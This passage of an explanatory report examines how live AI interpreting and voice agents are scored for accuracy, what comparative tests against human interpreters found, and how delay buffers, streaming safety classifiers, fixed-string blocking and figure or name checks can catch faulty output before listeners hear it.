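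### One courtroom sentence, scored

Braun and Singureanu tested AI interpreting between English and Romanian in simulated trials at the University of Surrey. One sentence explained that the defendant is "presumed innocent unless and until the evidence satisfies you" that he dishonestly took someone else's property, intending to keep it from its owner permanently. The Romanian output contained seven errors. They used NER's names for the grades, which the table converts to NTR's.

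| What went wrong in the Romanian | Type | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Presumed innocent" became "considered not guilty", which may suggest that he is innocent as a matter of fact | Substitution | Critical | 1 |
| "Unless and until" became the ungrammatical "than and until" | Form: correctness | Major | 0.5 |
| The evidence has to "please" rather than satisfy | Substitution | Critical | 1 |
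| The formal address to the court became an informal "you" | Substitution | Critical | 1 |
| The verb for taking the property has a form that does not exist | Form: correctness | Minor | 0.25 |
| The word for property suggests land or buildings | Substitution | Major | 0.5 |
| "Of it" is missing, so the sentence ends abruptly | Omission | Minor | 0.25 |
| **Total** | | | **4.5** |

The output has 31 words, so its accuracy rate is (31 − 4.5) ÷ 31, or 85.5%.

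Some of these grades are debatable. "The evidence pleases you" is clearly a critical error, since it replaces a legal test with taste. The grade for the informal "you" is less certain. Braun and Singureanu object that it no longer identifies the court as the decision-maker, but a listener in the room might still understand who is meant. Regrading it as minor would lower the total to 3.75. The sentence would still fail, but in a closer case a single grade could determine whether it passes.

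Automatic measures differed in how far they placed the sentence below the system's average for simultaneous interpreting into Romanian. BERTScore, which compares the output with a reference translation by the similarity of the words' meanings, gave it 81, against an average of 84.7. Two measures trained on human ratings of translations scored it further below average. BLEURT gave it 62, against 69.9, and COMET gave it 60, against 80.7. A COMET score that low could prompt an auditor to look at the sentence, but only a reader of both languages could then find that the legal test had changed.

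### What a 98% pass mark allows

The hour-long briefing delivers 7,800 words in the other language, so the output can lose 156 points (2%) and still pass. If every error were critical, the audience could hear 156 plausible falsehoods in that hour, which is 2.6 a minute, or one in every two segments. The output would have the same accuracy rate with 624 minor errors, two in each segment, which would not harm most listeners.

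No real system makes only critical errors, but an average can easily hide a few of them. The courtroom sentence would pass as part of a 225-word speech with no other errors, since its deduction of 4.5 is 2% of 225. The rest of the speech would take a minute and a half. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker's worked example is a 162-word film monologue, captioned live in Spanish by a student. Because of one critical error, viewers read that "you" left when the warden's prisoner had gone. The captions still score 98.76%. The assessment points out the misleading line but rates the captions good, which is reasonable for a film.

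Weighting critical errors more heavily would help somewhat. In NTR, a critical error counts as much as four minor ones. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) uses a scale from the Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a general framework for grading translations. That scale deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major error and 25 for a critical error. The courtroom sentence loses 87 points on it, 86% of them for its three critical errors, compared with 67% under NTR.

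Ding used only two grades and made one major error equal to five minor ones. Ding chose this ratio after informally asking ten working interpreters, and a large evaluation of machine translation had adopted the same ratio because it gave the most stable rankings. With this ratio, the best system beat 21 or 22 of 26 human performances on the prepared speech, but with other weightings it beat as few as 15. Ding's major errors include both lost and falsified messages, which NTR separates.

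Whatever the weights, similar totals can come from different kinds of error. On one half of the prepared speech, Ding's best system scored 7.0 and the eight strongest interpreters averaged 6.0, where lower is better. The interpreters' errors were mostly omissions, whereas the system mostly got things wrong. It made four major errors of meaning or logic, against an average of 1.2 for the interpreters. It made no minor omissions and dropped no items from lists, while the interpreters averaged 5.9 and 4.5 respectively.

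An accuracy rate is useful for comparing systems or tracking one system over time. Anyone who publishes one should also give the number of critical errors, because a briefing with 98% accuracy could contain three critical errors in an hour or ninety.

### When leaving out a sentence costs less

Suppose a cook on television lists nine ingredients in a sentence and the captions leave out three. Each is a minor omission, so the captions lose 0.75 points. Leaving out the whole sentence counts as a single major omission and loses only 0.5 points, so a captioner would score higher by skipping the sentence than by captioning six of the nine ingredients.

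Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker raise this case and defend the result, arguing that viewers who see six ingredients may cook with six, but cannot end up with the wrong recipe if they never see the sentence. Captioners who keep dropping sentences will lose points each time, and the overall assessment will take the habit into account. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker recommend that captioners who have to cut part of a sentence show "(…)", as some British broadcasters do, so that viewers know something is missing.

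Scoring omissions lightly is defensible for recipes, because a viewer who misses one doesn't cook the dish, but not for warnings. If the translation omits the warning about the second dose, a seventy-year-old listener may go and have it next week. NTR deducts half a point for this, the same as for a missing joke, because only errors that state something false are graded critical. The omitted allergy questions that Flores and colleagues found would be scored just as lightly. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* points out that even a single dropped word can matter in medicine, giving the difference between "intermittent" and "constant" as an example.

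If the official's sentences average 25 words, a system could stay silent for half of the hour-long briefing, translate the rest flawlessly, and still score exactly 98%. Each minute of silence omits 5.2 sentences and loses 2.6 points, so the system would lose 78 points against 3,900 words delivered. If the sentences were half as long, it could miss 20 minutes and get the same score. Any auditor who wrote the overall assessment would reject such a performance, but it would pass on a dashboard that showed only the rate.

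The simplest repair is for the auditor to grade each error by NTR and then record separately whether it could lead someone to do something harmful, which is the question Flores and colleagues asked. The missing dose warning still counts as a major omission, so the score stays comparable with other NTR scores, and the separate record keeps the potential harm visible whatever the average is.

### One error that fails a speech

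In WHO's test, graders gave each segment of a speech 1 for good, 0.5 for poor or 0 for unacceptable. A speech needed 75% to pass, which is undemanding because a speech with half its segments good and half poor would pass.

Under a second, much stricter rule, a single "reputational risk" failed a speech regardless of its score. Graders noted as a risk anything in the output that could damage the image of WHO or of the speaker and their country, ridicule the speaker, cause a diplomatic problem or disrupt the meeting. Every interpretation in the test contained at least one, so all of them failed.

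A veto like this suits cases where one error does harm that accuracy elsewhere can't offset. An ambassador whose country is called "Chris" instead of Greece will be upset even if every other segment is accurate. But WHO's veto protects reputations, and the health department's main concern is safety. In one speech, a fall in maternal mortality "by about 70%" became a fall "to about 70%" in French and Russian. That is a critical error under NTR, but it might not embarrass anyone. The department would have to write its own veto list, and the obvious candidates are the doses, ages and dates that it already requires the system to convey in full.

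Longer sessions are also more likely to fail because of a veto. If each segment had a one in a thousand chance of containing a vetoed error, the same system would fail a ten-segment speech about 1% of the time and the 312-segment briefing about 27% of the time. Human interpreters would fail long sessions too. The veto therefore works best on a fixed set of test speeches, where the number of segments is the same for every system. For live sessions, the operator can count vetoed errors per hour and treat each one as a reason to issue a correction.

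### Scoring an agent with no speaker to translate

For the clinic's voice agent, an auditor can use the clinic's documents as the source. NTR wasn't designed for this, so the adaptation would need a trial before anyone relied on its numbers.

Suppose the documents say that patients must not eat for twelve hours before a certain blood test, may drink water, and should speak to a nurse first if they take insulin. A caller asks whether she can have breakfast. The agent replies, "Don't eat for ten hours before the test. You can drink water or black coffee."

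Saying "ten" instead of "twelve" is a substitution. It is plausible but false, so it is a critical error with a 1-point deduction. The black coffee is an addition. The agent falsely presented it as the clinic's advice, and a caller would act on it, so auditors deduct another point even if they don't know whether coffee would spoil this particular test. Leaving out the insulin warning is a major omission, with a 0.5-point deduction and a mark for possible harm. The 15-word answer loses 2.5 points in total and scores 83%. If the agent speaks 300 words during the call and makes no other errors, the whole call scores 99.2%.

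Greetings and small talk make this dilution worse than it is in interpreting, because they add words but few chances for error. An auditor can reduce it by counting only the words in answers that draw on the documents, or by reporting the share of calls that contain a critical error.

An interpreter should convey nearly everything the speaker says, but the agent shouldn't read out the whole leaflet, so omissions need a new definition. Leaving something out counts as an omission only if the caller asked for it or the answer is unsafe without it. The insulin warning meets the second condition, and the clinic's parking arrangements meet neither. Deciding what makes an answer unsafe takes medical knowledge, so a nurse should help write the rule.

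A recognition error occurs when the agent mishears the caller. If it mishears the name of a test, it may give a correct answer about a different test. That answer would match the clinic's documents, so the auditor also has to listen to the caller's question. An agent that accurately repeats an out-of-date leaflet will score 100%, so the clinic has to check its documents separately.

Some live output, such as a chatbot's streamed answer to a general question, has no source to compare it with. An accuracy rate then has no meaning, because nothing can count as omitted or added. A reviewer can fact-check the answer instead, but has to find the evidence for each claim. The reviewer can also still score the answer's form and any contradictions within it.

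WHO had graders who knew no Chinese assess translations of one Chinese speech without looking at the original. They judged only whether the output was comprehensible, and the average grade was 35%. Such a test can reveal output that makes no sense, although graders may mark the system down when the speaker was confused. It can't detect a wrong date, because "the fifth of March" is as comprehensible as "the fifteenth".

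## What tests of live AI interpreting have found

Researchers have tested AI interpreting at a staged lecture, in mock trials, on speeches to the World Health Assembly and on conversations between doctors and patients. Their percentages are hard to compare because each team scored differently. A grader using WHO's scale could well have given 0 to the courtroom sentence that scored 85.5% under NTR. The most informative tests had people and machines interpret the same speech.

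### People and machines on the same speech

Korybski, Figiel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimenting with Machine Interpreting in the PL-EN Language Pair*, describe an event they staged at the University of Warsaw in June 2025. An expert on Japanese history gave a 40-minute lecture in English, with an introduction and audience questions in Polish. Two interpreters accredited by EU institutions, two students in their final year of training and two commercial AI systems interpreted the event. Two evaluators then counted the errors in three samples.

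| Sample | Accredited interpreters | Students | AI system 1 | AI system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish to English, 899 words | 5 | 8 | 20 | 19 |
| English to Polish, 667 words | 4 | 14 | 18 | 17 |
| Polish to English, 507 words | 2 | 5 | 15 | 15 |

Over the three samples, the professionals made one error per 190 source words or so, the students one per 77 and the machines one per 40. At the pace of the health briefing, a machine would make an error about every 18 seconds and a professional about every minute and a half. The counts treat a grammar slip and a reversed meaning as equal errors, and the paper doesn't mention hiding from the evaluators which transcripts came from machines. Still, lenient marking of the professionals probably doesn't explain a gap of nearly five to one between them and the machines.

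Eight months later, the best systems did much better on prepared speech. In February 2026 Ding tested Tencent Meeting, Microsoft Teams, Youdao, iFlyrec and Doubao from English into Chinese and compared them with 14 professionals and 12 advanced students. The best system beat most of these 26 people on a prepared speech that Rishi Sunak had read out as British prime minister. But on an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, the best system score beat only 3 of the 26 people on the first half and 10 on the second.

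That fits the Warsaw result, since the organisers there had asked the lecturer not to read from a script. The missing script may not be the only cause, though, because Ding used just one speech and one interview, and the interview was also faster (170 words a minute against 140) and had two speakers. Both recordings were otherwise easy, with native speakers and standard accents. If the pattern holds, the health department could get a good translation of the official's prepared statement and a poor one of the answers to reporters, from the same system in the same hour. Interpreters probably spend more of their time on unscripted speech, since 13 of the 14 professionals said it makes up about half or more of what they usually interpret.

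The AI systems differed widely from one another as well as from the people. On the second half of the prepared speech, the worst system's error score was almost five times the best one's (34.8 against 7.0), and the two weakest systems did worse than all 26 people on both recordings. Buyers can't use these results to choose a product, because Ding identifies the systems only by randomly assigned letters.

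Without time pressure, a machine can make fewer errors than a human interpreter. *Simultaneous Interpreting and AI Text-Mediated Output* (Ioannidis, 2026) compared the official Greek interpreting of three European Parliament speeches with DeepL's translation of their transcripts. The interpreting contained 49 errors, 31 of them omissions, while DeepL's translation contained 28 errors and no omissions. Major errors were rare in both, with four in the interpreting and three in the translation. Because DeepL had the complete text, the comparison shows how good the translation step can be at its best. A live system has to translate sentences before they are finished.

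### Scores against a pass mark

WHO's 2025 test of Wordly, an AI interpreting product, covers more language pairs than any of the other tests. WHO had Wordly interpret 18 of the Assembly's speeches, three in each of its six official languages, into the other five languages. One of the 90 interpretations passed, an Australian speech interpreted from English into French, which scored 83%. The average score was 46% and the lowest was 5%. Slides by Braun and Singureanu later reported the result as one in 90 segments, but each of the 90 was a whole speech.

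Graders noted one to nine reputational risks in each interpretation, for a total of 228, or nearly one per minute of speech. The voice sometimes started more than 32 seconds after the speaker, compared with the usual few seconds for a human interpreter. Because of this lag, the last sentences of a speech sometimes never came out. The average was 48% when the testers specified the speaker's language in advance and 40% when the system had to detect it, although the speeches in the two groups also differed.

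WHO had picked the speeches because they were difficult. Fourteen of the 18 contained figures, and the team classed half of them as very fast. Most of the graders were WHO's own interpreters and translators, whose jobs such a product might threaten, and they didn't grade human interpretations of the same speeches. The test is good evidence that the product wasn't ready for the World Health Assembly, but it doesn't measure how much worse the product was than a human interpreter.

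In April 2026, Braun and Singureanu presented the results of their simulated trials at Surrey. They had given the system about 400 general legal terms and some proper names in advance. Its accuracy rate was 93.63% when it interpreted simultaneously from English into Romanian. In consecutive mode, it was 91.14% into Romanian and 87.62% into English. All three rates are below the 98% pass mark. Even at the best of them, the system would lose about 497 points over the hour-long briefing, more than three times the loss allowed at the pass mark.

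For comparison, Braun and Singureanu cite a 2024 study by Rodríguez González, in which professional conference interpreters scored 97.93 to 98.24%. Those interpreters worked on different material, so the gap of roughly four to ten points is only a rough guide. In another study that the slides cite, human respeakers producing live captions in a second language also missed the pass mark, scoring between 94.4% and 96.3%.

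Points lost to omissions rose from 0.18 per 100 words in simultaneous mode to 3.77 in consecutive mode into Romanian and 7.55 into English, even though consecutive interpreting should be easier for a machine because it can hear the whole turn before translating. The machine gave no translation of "Where had you been earlier that day?" and reduced "Can you tell the court whether you have children?" to "Children". The cause isn't certain, but a system that has to detect when each person starts and stops talking may miss short turns.

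In Ding's prepared speech, the people mostly left things out and the best system mostly got things wrong. The interview fit that pattern. On its first half, the three best systems averaged 11 major errors of meaning and hardly any major omissions, whereas the four people with the closest total scores averaged about six of each. The machines at Surrey and WHO didn't fit the pattern, because they lost whole sentences. People and machines seem to differ in which material they leave out. Ding's strongest interpreters mostly dropped minor details and kept the main message, but nothing suggests that the Surrey system dropped a question because it mattered less than the others.

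### Doctors and patients

Two clinical comparisons published in 2026 appear to disagree. *Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared certified medical interpreters with an app built at the researchers' own institution, UTHealth Houston. The test used 33 scripted lines from ear, nose and throat appointments, in English and Spanish. Nine bilingual clinicians rated the recordings on a five-point scale. They weren't told which recordings were the app's, but they may have recognized its synthetic voice.

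The app averaged 4.70 for conveying the meaning, and the interpreters averaged 4.82. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat the app as no worse if they could be confident that the gap was under 0.3 points, and it met that test on meaning and terminology. The app scored far lower on fluency (3.72 against 4.86), and clinicians were less confident in using its translations (4.22 against 4.82). Its clumsy voice may have made them trust accurate translations too little, which is the opposite of a fluent voice hiding an error. But the clinicians often disagreed with each other, and the test used scripted lines, which are easier than real conversation.

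*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* used doctors' real speech to patients, including fillers and half-finished sentences. A researcher spoke 14 passages into the app, and interpreters translated the same passages, in six languages. A clinician judged 33.3% of the app's translations clinically wrong, compared with 4.8% of the interpreters'.

The results varied widely between languages. *There's not an APP for That* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the same paper, lists two clinically wrong translations out of 14 in Spanish, two in Vietnamese, seven in Swahili and eight in Burmese. The interpreters made no clinically important errors in four of the languages, but three of their 14 Amharic translations were clinically wrong. The clinician judged all the translations after they had been translated back into English, so a back-translator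 could have added an error or hidden one.

The two results are compatible, partly because Singh and colleagues tested only Spanish, one of the two languages in which Google's app did best. An average rating, like an accuracy rate, can also hide a few dangerous translations. If a clinician rated 12 translations at 5 and two at 2, the average would still be about 4.6. The share of dangerous translations is more useful to a clinic, but data on it are scarce. In a review of the field, *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, Briva-Iglesias (2026) describes research on direct speech translation in health care as thinner and harder to interpret than research on written translation.

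### Captions, newer models and rare errors

The most favourable recent figures for live translated captions come from a benchmark by Slator, which reports on the language industry. According to TechIntelPro's *DeepL Voice Tops Benchmark for AI Meeting Translation* (2026), human evaluators gave DeepL's captions 96.4 out of 100 in Zoom and 96.3 in Microsoft Teams, while competing tools scored 87 to 89. These are quality scores, not NTR accuracy rates, so a 96 doesn't mean that the captions nearly reached the 98% pass mark. The scores also don't measure how many critical errors viewers saw.

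Google, OpenAI and DeepL have all released new interpreting models since May 2026, and the Warsaw, WHO, Surrey and Ding tests all used older systems. *EviSI* (September 2026) has more recent data. Professional interpreters scored 2,034 outputs from six commercial speech-to-speech systems working between English and Chinese. But the study was designed to test an automatic evaluator, and it identifies the systems only as H1 to H6. The two companies in the Warsaw test had also asked Korybski and colleagues not to name them. A health department will rarely find published results for a particular product in a particular language, and any it does find may describe a version that the vendor has since replaced.

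The tests are also too short to catch rare errors. The three Warsaw samples contain 2,073 words of source speech, or about 16 minutes at the pace of the briefing, and Ding ran each system only once on each recording. A system that announced a wrong dose once every two hours could easily complete either test without making that error. Because every test used a speaker or a script as the source, none of them measures how often a voice agent like the clinic's gives callers wrong information.

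### Which failures are peculiar to machines

People and machines both confuse similar ideas, lose figures and have trouble with unfamiliar names. The interpreter in Ioannidis's study turned an "economic footprint" into an environmental one. WHO's graders found that Wordly had major problems with figures, especially those with many zeros. According to WHO, an interpreter who doesn't recognise a president's name can leave it out and use the title. But Wordly couldn't do this, and in Arabic it turned Brunei's full name into "the brunette Russel".

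Other failures would be very strange coming from a trained interpreter. The table gives an example of each, with an estimate of how likely a listener is to notice it.

| Failure | Example | Reported by | Would a listener notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation read aloud | The voice starts a sentence with "dot" | Korybski and colleagues | Yes |
| Invented words | A question about picking up clothes becomes "re-copying of hini" | Braun and Singureanu | Yes |
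| Wrong output language | The system repeats an English-speaking chair in English, often inaccurately | WHO | Yes |
| Self-correction taken literally | A lecturer says "sorry" while fixing a quotation, and the output says "America is sorry" | Korybski and colleagues | Probably |
| Two speakers merged | "Thank you for having me" and the reply "Not at all" become thanks for not having to come in person | Ding | Perhaps |
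| Wrong gender | A female WHO regional director becomes a man | WHO | Only if they know who she is |
| Final sentences dropped | The voice stops before it has interpreted the end of the speech | WHO | Probably not |
| False claim built on one wrong word | "Engineering leads" at a company become a leak of engineering information | Ding | Probably not |

Ding has the best evidence that some of these errors are peculiar to machines, because 26 people interpreted the same recordings. None of them merged the two speakers, and none translated "march", used to mean steady progress, as the month, as four of the five systems did. WHO and Surrey had no interpreters working on the same material, so calling their examples machine failures is a judgement based on how interpreters normally work.

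Several of the failures arise because the system works only from the words. "Director" has no gender in English, but many languages require one, and a human interpreter can usually see the person or already knows who she is. None of the five systems Ding tested indicated a change of speaker in its translation, which is a serious weakness for a briefing where reporters ask questions. The spoken "dot" has a different origin. It also appeared in the captions, so the fault must have arisen before the text reached the synthetic voice. Korybski and colleagues also list sudden, random switches of language among the machines' errors.

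Speakers' self-corrections matter most for the briefing. Human interpreters often smooth them out, and in the Warsaw samples they made ten times as many helpful edits as the machines did. When the lecturer corrected the quotation about the Pacific, one system rendered it as an apology from America and the other reduced the whole sentence to the word "one". If the official says "the fifth, sorry, the fifteenth of March", a system that handles corrections this badly might give either date or both.

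None of these tests measured which errors ordinary listeners catch, so the estimates in the table are inferences. Listeners are most likely to miss fluent errors. When a speaker at the World Health Assembly mentioned hepatitis in French, the Arabic output had "Ebola" instead, which is just as plausible a topic for that meeting. At Surrey, "What did the officer say or do when you woke up?" became "When did you wake up?", a normal question to ask a witness.

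In a conversation, an odd reply can reveal errors like these. If a witness answered "about seven", the lawyer would realize that the question had been mistranslated. The audience at a briefing mostly listens, so a false statement can go unnoticed. If the official leaves the warning about the second dose until the end and the AI voice stops early, people listening in the other language will think the speech has ended.

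## Checks that fit into the delay before release

Live subtitlers had to decide when to correct their mistakes long before AI systems produced captions. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker described three arrangements in 2017. British subtitlers worked alone and corrected errors after the words appeared on screen. French teams of three or four people corrected them before viewers saw the text. In Flanders, an interpreter, a respeaker and a subtitler produced live subtitles in a second language, and the broadcaster delayed its signal so that they could edit the subtitles before they aired.

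The British method needs only one person and adds no delay, but viewers see the errors, and the subtitler falls behind while fixing them. The French and Flemish methods need more people and more time. Operators of live AI systems have the same choice, except that software can do some of the checking.

### The seven-second delay

Radio stations have delayed live programmes for decades. EBSCO's *Tape-Delay Broadcasting* describes the original equipment, a tape a few seconds long that delayed a call-in show so the station could delete objectionable words. According to 99% Invisible's *Bleep*, most "live" radio goes out seven seconds late. Radio World's *A Push for a Longer Delay* explains that about seven seconds is long enough for the presenter to react and press a button. The figure therefore depends on how fast staff react, and is little guide to how long listeners would wait. The American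 company Clear Channel installed systems with delays of up to 20 seconds, mainly for programmes that somebody monitors from the studio.

*Flashback #9.2*, a history by the delay-unit maker Eventide, describes how radio stations with tape delays played a bleep or a jingle for seven seconds while the offending stretch of tape ran through the machine. Digital units have a "dump" button that skips the stretch at once. But skipping uses up the delay, so a station that dumps all seven seconds has no protection if the caller swears again straight away. Radio World's *Find the Time to Save the Fine* describes a unit that lets the station dump as little as one second, and that rebuilds the delay so gradually that listeners don't hear it.

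A buffer for AI interpreting would have the same weakness. After skipping a faulty sentence, the system would have to rebuild the buffer before the next fault, perhaps by pausing a little longer between sentences.

### How many words get through

A simple formula gives the exposure in words:

words released = speech rate × (detection time + stopping time − buffer)

Detection time starts when the faulty words enter the buffer and ends when the checker raises an alarm. Stopping time is how long it then takes to cut the sound. If the two add up to less than the delay, none of the faulty words reach the audience.

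Suppose the translation of the health briefing gives the date as "the fifth of March" instead of the fifteenth. A checker takes 4 seconds to detect the error and 0.5 seconds to stop the voice, and the buffer holds 2 seconds of speech. At 130 words a minute, or 2.17 words a second, the audience hears 2.17 × (4 + 0.5 − 2) = 5.4 words from the error onward. The table compares this checker with the human supervisor from the earlier example, who takes ten seconds.

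| Buffer | Words released, 4.5-second checker | Words released, 10-second supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 22 |
| 2 seconds | 5 | 17 |
| 4.5 seconds | 0 | 12 |
| 7 seconds | 0 | 7 |
| 10 seconds | 0 | 0 |

Those five words include the date. Listeners would hear "the fifth of March" and perhaps one more word before the voice stopped. The sudden silence might make them suspicious, but they would still have the wrong date. When the fault is a single word, a buffer that is slightly too short is hardly better than none. It helps more with faults that continue, such as a voice speaking the wrong language.

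*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar formula for chatbots, which counts the extra tokens (words or pieces of words) that get out while a check runs. The formula divides the time the check takes by the time the model takes to write one token, rounds up, and subtracts one. In the paper's closest case, the check took 9.5 milliseconds and the model wrote a token every 9.8 milliseconds, so no extra token got out. If the model wrote a token every 3 milliseconds, three would get out during the same check. But the formula covers only computing time. Some faults can be recognised only after several more words, and the wait for those words should also count towards the detection time.

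The delay helps only if the checker receives the output before the audience does. A supervisor who listens to the same earphone feed as the audience hears an error when they do, too late to stop it.

All the output also has to pass through the check. *Ottilie* (2026) describes an AI host for live shopping broadcasts. Its check covers everything the host might say aloud: its replies, its stock phrases, the viewers' messages it reads out, and even the viewers' names. At first the captions ran more than ten seconds ahead of the voice, because the system issued them as soon as it synthesised the speech. Viewers could therefore have read a remark even if the voice had been muted before speaking it. The developers now release each caption together with its sound.

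### Judging an answer before it is finished

Most software that stops live output looks for harmful content, such as abuse or instructions for violence. It uses a safety classifier, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Older classifiers need the complete answer, which a streaming chatbot has already shown by the time they can check it. Newer ones score unfinished text but differ in how much they wait for.

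Some classifiers score every token, so they react fastest but with the least information about what comes next. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that stops an answer about preventing overdoses at the words "how to overdose". A health briefing could easily contain similar phrases.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that waits for a full sentence before checking a chatbot's output. It holds each finished chunk of text in a buffer and releases it only after a separate model has checked everything so far. Meanwhile, the chatbot writes the next chunk. The average test answer had 16 chunks of about ten tokens each, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Stopping the chatbot for every check would have added 576 milliseconds to the answer. Checking while the chatbot kept writing added only 36 milliseconds at ordinary writing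 speeds, and about 100 at the fastest speed tested. Yu and colleagues estimated these delays by replaying stored answers, without live users.

Kavumba and colleagues instead trained a classifier, StreamGuard, to predict how harmful an unfinished answer is likely to become. For each unfinished answer in the training data, they had four language models write four continuations each. A safety model scored all 16 for harm, and StreamGuard learned to predict the average. It can therefore give a high score to "To build a bomb, first you must" before anything harmful has appeared.

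FreoStream uses a small classifier to score every token. When the classifier flags a token, a second model predicts how the text will continue, reasons about the text and its predicted continuation, and classifies the whole as safe or unsafe. The system blocks the answer only if both models find it unsafe. Adding the second model cut false alarms on sensitive but harmless requests from 28.7% to 7.2%. However, the chatbot keeps writing while the second model runs. The second model can generate up to 1,024 tokens, which would take about five seconds at 200 tokens a second. An unbuffered voice could say 11 words in that time.

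The other two systems monitor a model's internal activity instead of its words. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing classifier for complete answers. The researchers used a tool to separate the classifier's internal activity into thousands of features, then picked a few dozen that were much more active on unsafe text than on safe text. A weighted sum of those features scores each token, with no further training. In 300 answers where people had marked the first unsafe token, NExT-Guard tended to stop close to the mark, while two competing systems often stopped too early.

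*PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a small add-on that detects unsafe answers from the chatbot's internal states, which avoids running a second large model. Of the unsafe answers it detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. But only someone with access to the model's internals can install it, so a health department that rents a translation service would have to ask the vendor to do so.

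| System | Unsafe answers | Safe answers wrongly flagged | Added delay | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.5% caught within the first two sentences | 7.4% | About 36 milliseconds per answer | Yu and colleagues |
| StreamGuard | 92.6% caught by the end of the first unsafe passage, 4.9% never caught | 4.5% | 9.5 milliseconds per check, alongside the writing | Kavumba and colleagues |
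| FreoStream | 12.5% of attacks on the chatbot still succeeded | 7.2% | Similar to the classifier it builds on | Wang and colleagues |
| NExT-Guard | F1 score of 84.3 | Not in its main results | Not in its main results | Fang and colleagues |
| PGuard, best version for answers | F1 score of 86.0 | 4.4% | Under 3.6% | *PGuard* |

An F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, with 100 as the best. The rows come from different tests, so their scores can't be used to rank the systems. A single system's results also depend heavily on the material. SentGuard's false alarm rate ranged from 4.5% on one test set to 15.2% on another.

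The Alibaba team also retested NExT-Guard, which got an F1 score of only 63.4 and flagged 44% of safe answers. On the three test sets that both papers used, its scores were five to nine points lower than in the original paper. Most of the drop came from other sets, including one full of harmless answers that look dangerous. The retest isn't quite fair, because the Alibaba team had to choose the alarm threshold themselves and built NExT-Guard on a general language model instead of a safety classifier. Still, a buyer should be wary of any figure that comes only from a system's own developers.

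Kavumba and colleagues reported that 92.6% of StreamGuard's alarms were on time, but they counted an alarm as on time if it came before the end of the passage that people had marked as unsafe, usually one sentence. Without a buffer that holds a whole sentence, the audience could hear nearly all of the unsafe passage before such an alarm.

A false alarm at a live event leaves an unexplained gap in the speech. PGuard's versions flagged between 0.14% and 0.24% of the harmless answers in one collection of everyday requests, and between 4.4% and 5.4% in another. Over the briefing's 312 segments, the first range would probably mean no false alarms, while the second would mean 14 to 17 in the hour. These rates were measured on chatbot answers and may not hold for segments of a speech, so the health department should test any classifier on recordings of old briefings before allowing it to mute a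 live one.

These systems were tested only on text, except PGuard, which was tested on text and images. A chain of models produces text that a classifier can read, but speech from a single model is harder to check. Yu and colleagues leave audio to future work because harmful content may build up in the sound without clear sentence boundaries.

### Blocking a fixed string

An operator may also have a short list of phrases the system must never output. Software can check for these phrases exactly, whereas a classifier only estimates whether text is forbidden. But live text arrives in pieces, and the check can miss a phrase that is split between two of them.

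*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) solves this for rules made of two patterns. A rule takes effect once both patterns have appeared anywhere in the text. The software tracks how much of each pattern has matched, checks every new piece before releasing it, and withholds the piece that would complete the pair. In Frost's example, the patterns are the whole words "color" and "shape". If a piece ends in "color", the software provisionally counts the first pattern as matched. If the next piece starts with "s", the word is "colors", and the software cancels the match. When "color" later arrives again, followed by a space, the match becomes final. When "shape" arrives, the software withholds it.

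Frost proved that this method always makes the same decision as rereading the whole text each time a new piece arrives, however the text is divided. Two versions of the software, written in different programming languages, agreed with the full rereading in all 101,653 test cases for a company's actual rules and all 100,345 for a public set of rules. Checking 16,384 characters, or about 20 minutes of speech, took 30 milliseconds in total when the text came in pieces of 64 characters.

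The guarantee covers strings, not their meaning. Suppose the clinic forbids its voice agent to combine "stop taking" with "insulin". The software would block the good advice "Never stop taking your insulin" and let through the bad advice "You can skip your insulin". If the agent begins, "You can stop taking your", the software withholds "insulin", but the caller has already heard the first five words. The patterns can contain only unaccented Latin letters, digits and basic punctuation, so a rule about Arabic or Russian output would need an extended version. Frost warns that any extension needs a new proof and new tests.

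### Catching a wrong number, name or "not"

None of these checks would stop the wrong date, because "the fifth of March" isn't harmful content and no sensible list would forbid it. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker give a similar example of a serious error, in which captions say a government has cut spending by 50% when the speaker said 15%. Only a comparison with the source reveals such errors.

Comparing the full meaning of two sentences is slow and difficult, but comparing a few important items could be quick. The three checks below are proposals, and an operator would have to test them in each language before relying on them.

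In the first check, software converts every number in the transcript and the translation into digits, then compares the two lists. "Fifteenth" and the French "quinze", for example, both become 15. The warning about the second dose contains 65, 2 and 15, so the software raises an alarm if the translation contains a 5.

The software can flag an extra number immediately, but it has to wait for the sentence to end before flagging a missing one, because the translation may put that number later in the sentence. If the translation drops "over sixty-five" from the start of the warning, the wait is about six and a half seconds. Radio's seven-second delay would be just long enough to catch this, but a two-second buffer would be far too short. With short buffers, a figure check can block wrong numbers but will usually find missing ones too late.

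The software will raise false alarms. If the official says "the fifth, sorry, the fifteenth", a good translation may contain only 15, and the software will report a missing 5. It will also overlook some errors. The fall "by about 70%" that became a fall "to about 70%" would pass, because the number is the same.

The second check compares names in the transcript and the translation. Before the session, the health department lists the people, places, diseases and medicines likely to come up, with their correct names in each language. When a listed name appears in the transcript, its counterpart should appear in the translation, and no other name from the list should replace it. This would have caught the "Ebola" that replaced hepatitis in WHO's test. The software has to allow for grammatical endings, which change names in languages such as Polish, and for acceptable substitutes, such as "the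 minister" for the minister's name. The check doesn't cover names missing from the list.

The third check looks for a lost or added "not". It is the least reliable of the three because it can raise an alarm when the meaning is intact. For example, "Adults over sixty-five should wait until the fifteenth of March" conveys the dose warning well but contains no negative word. An alarm from this check shouldn't mute the voice by itself, but it could send the sentence to a slower model that compares the two meanings.

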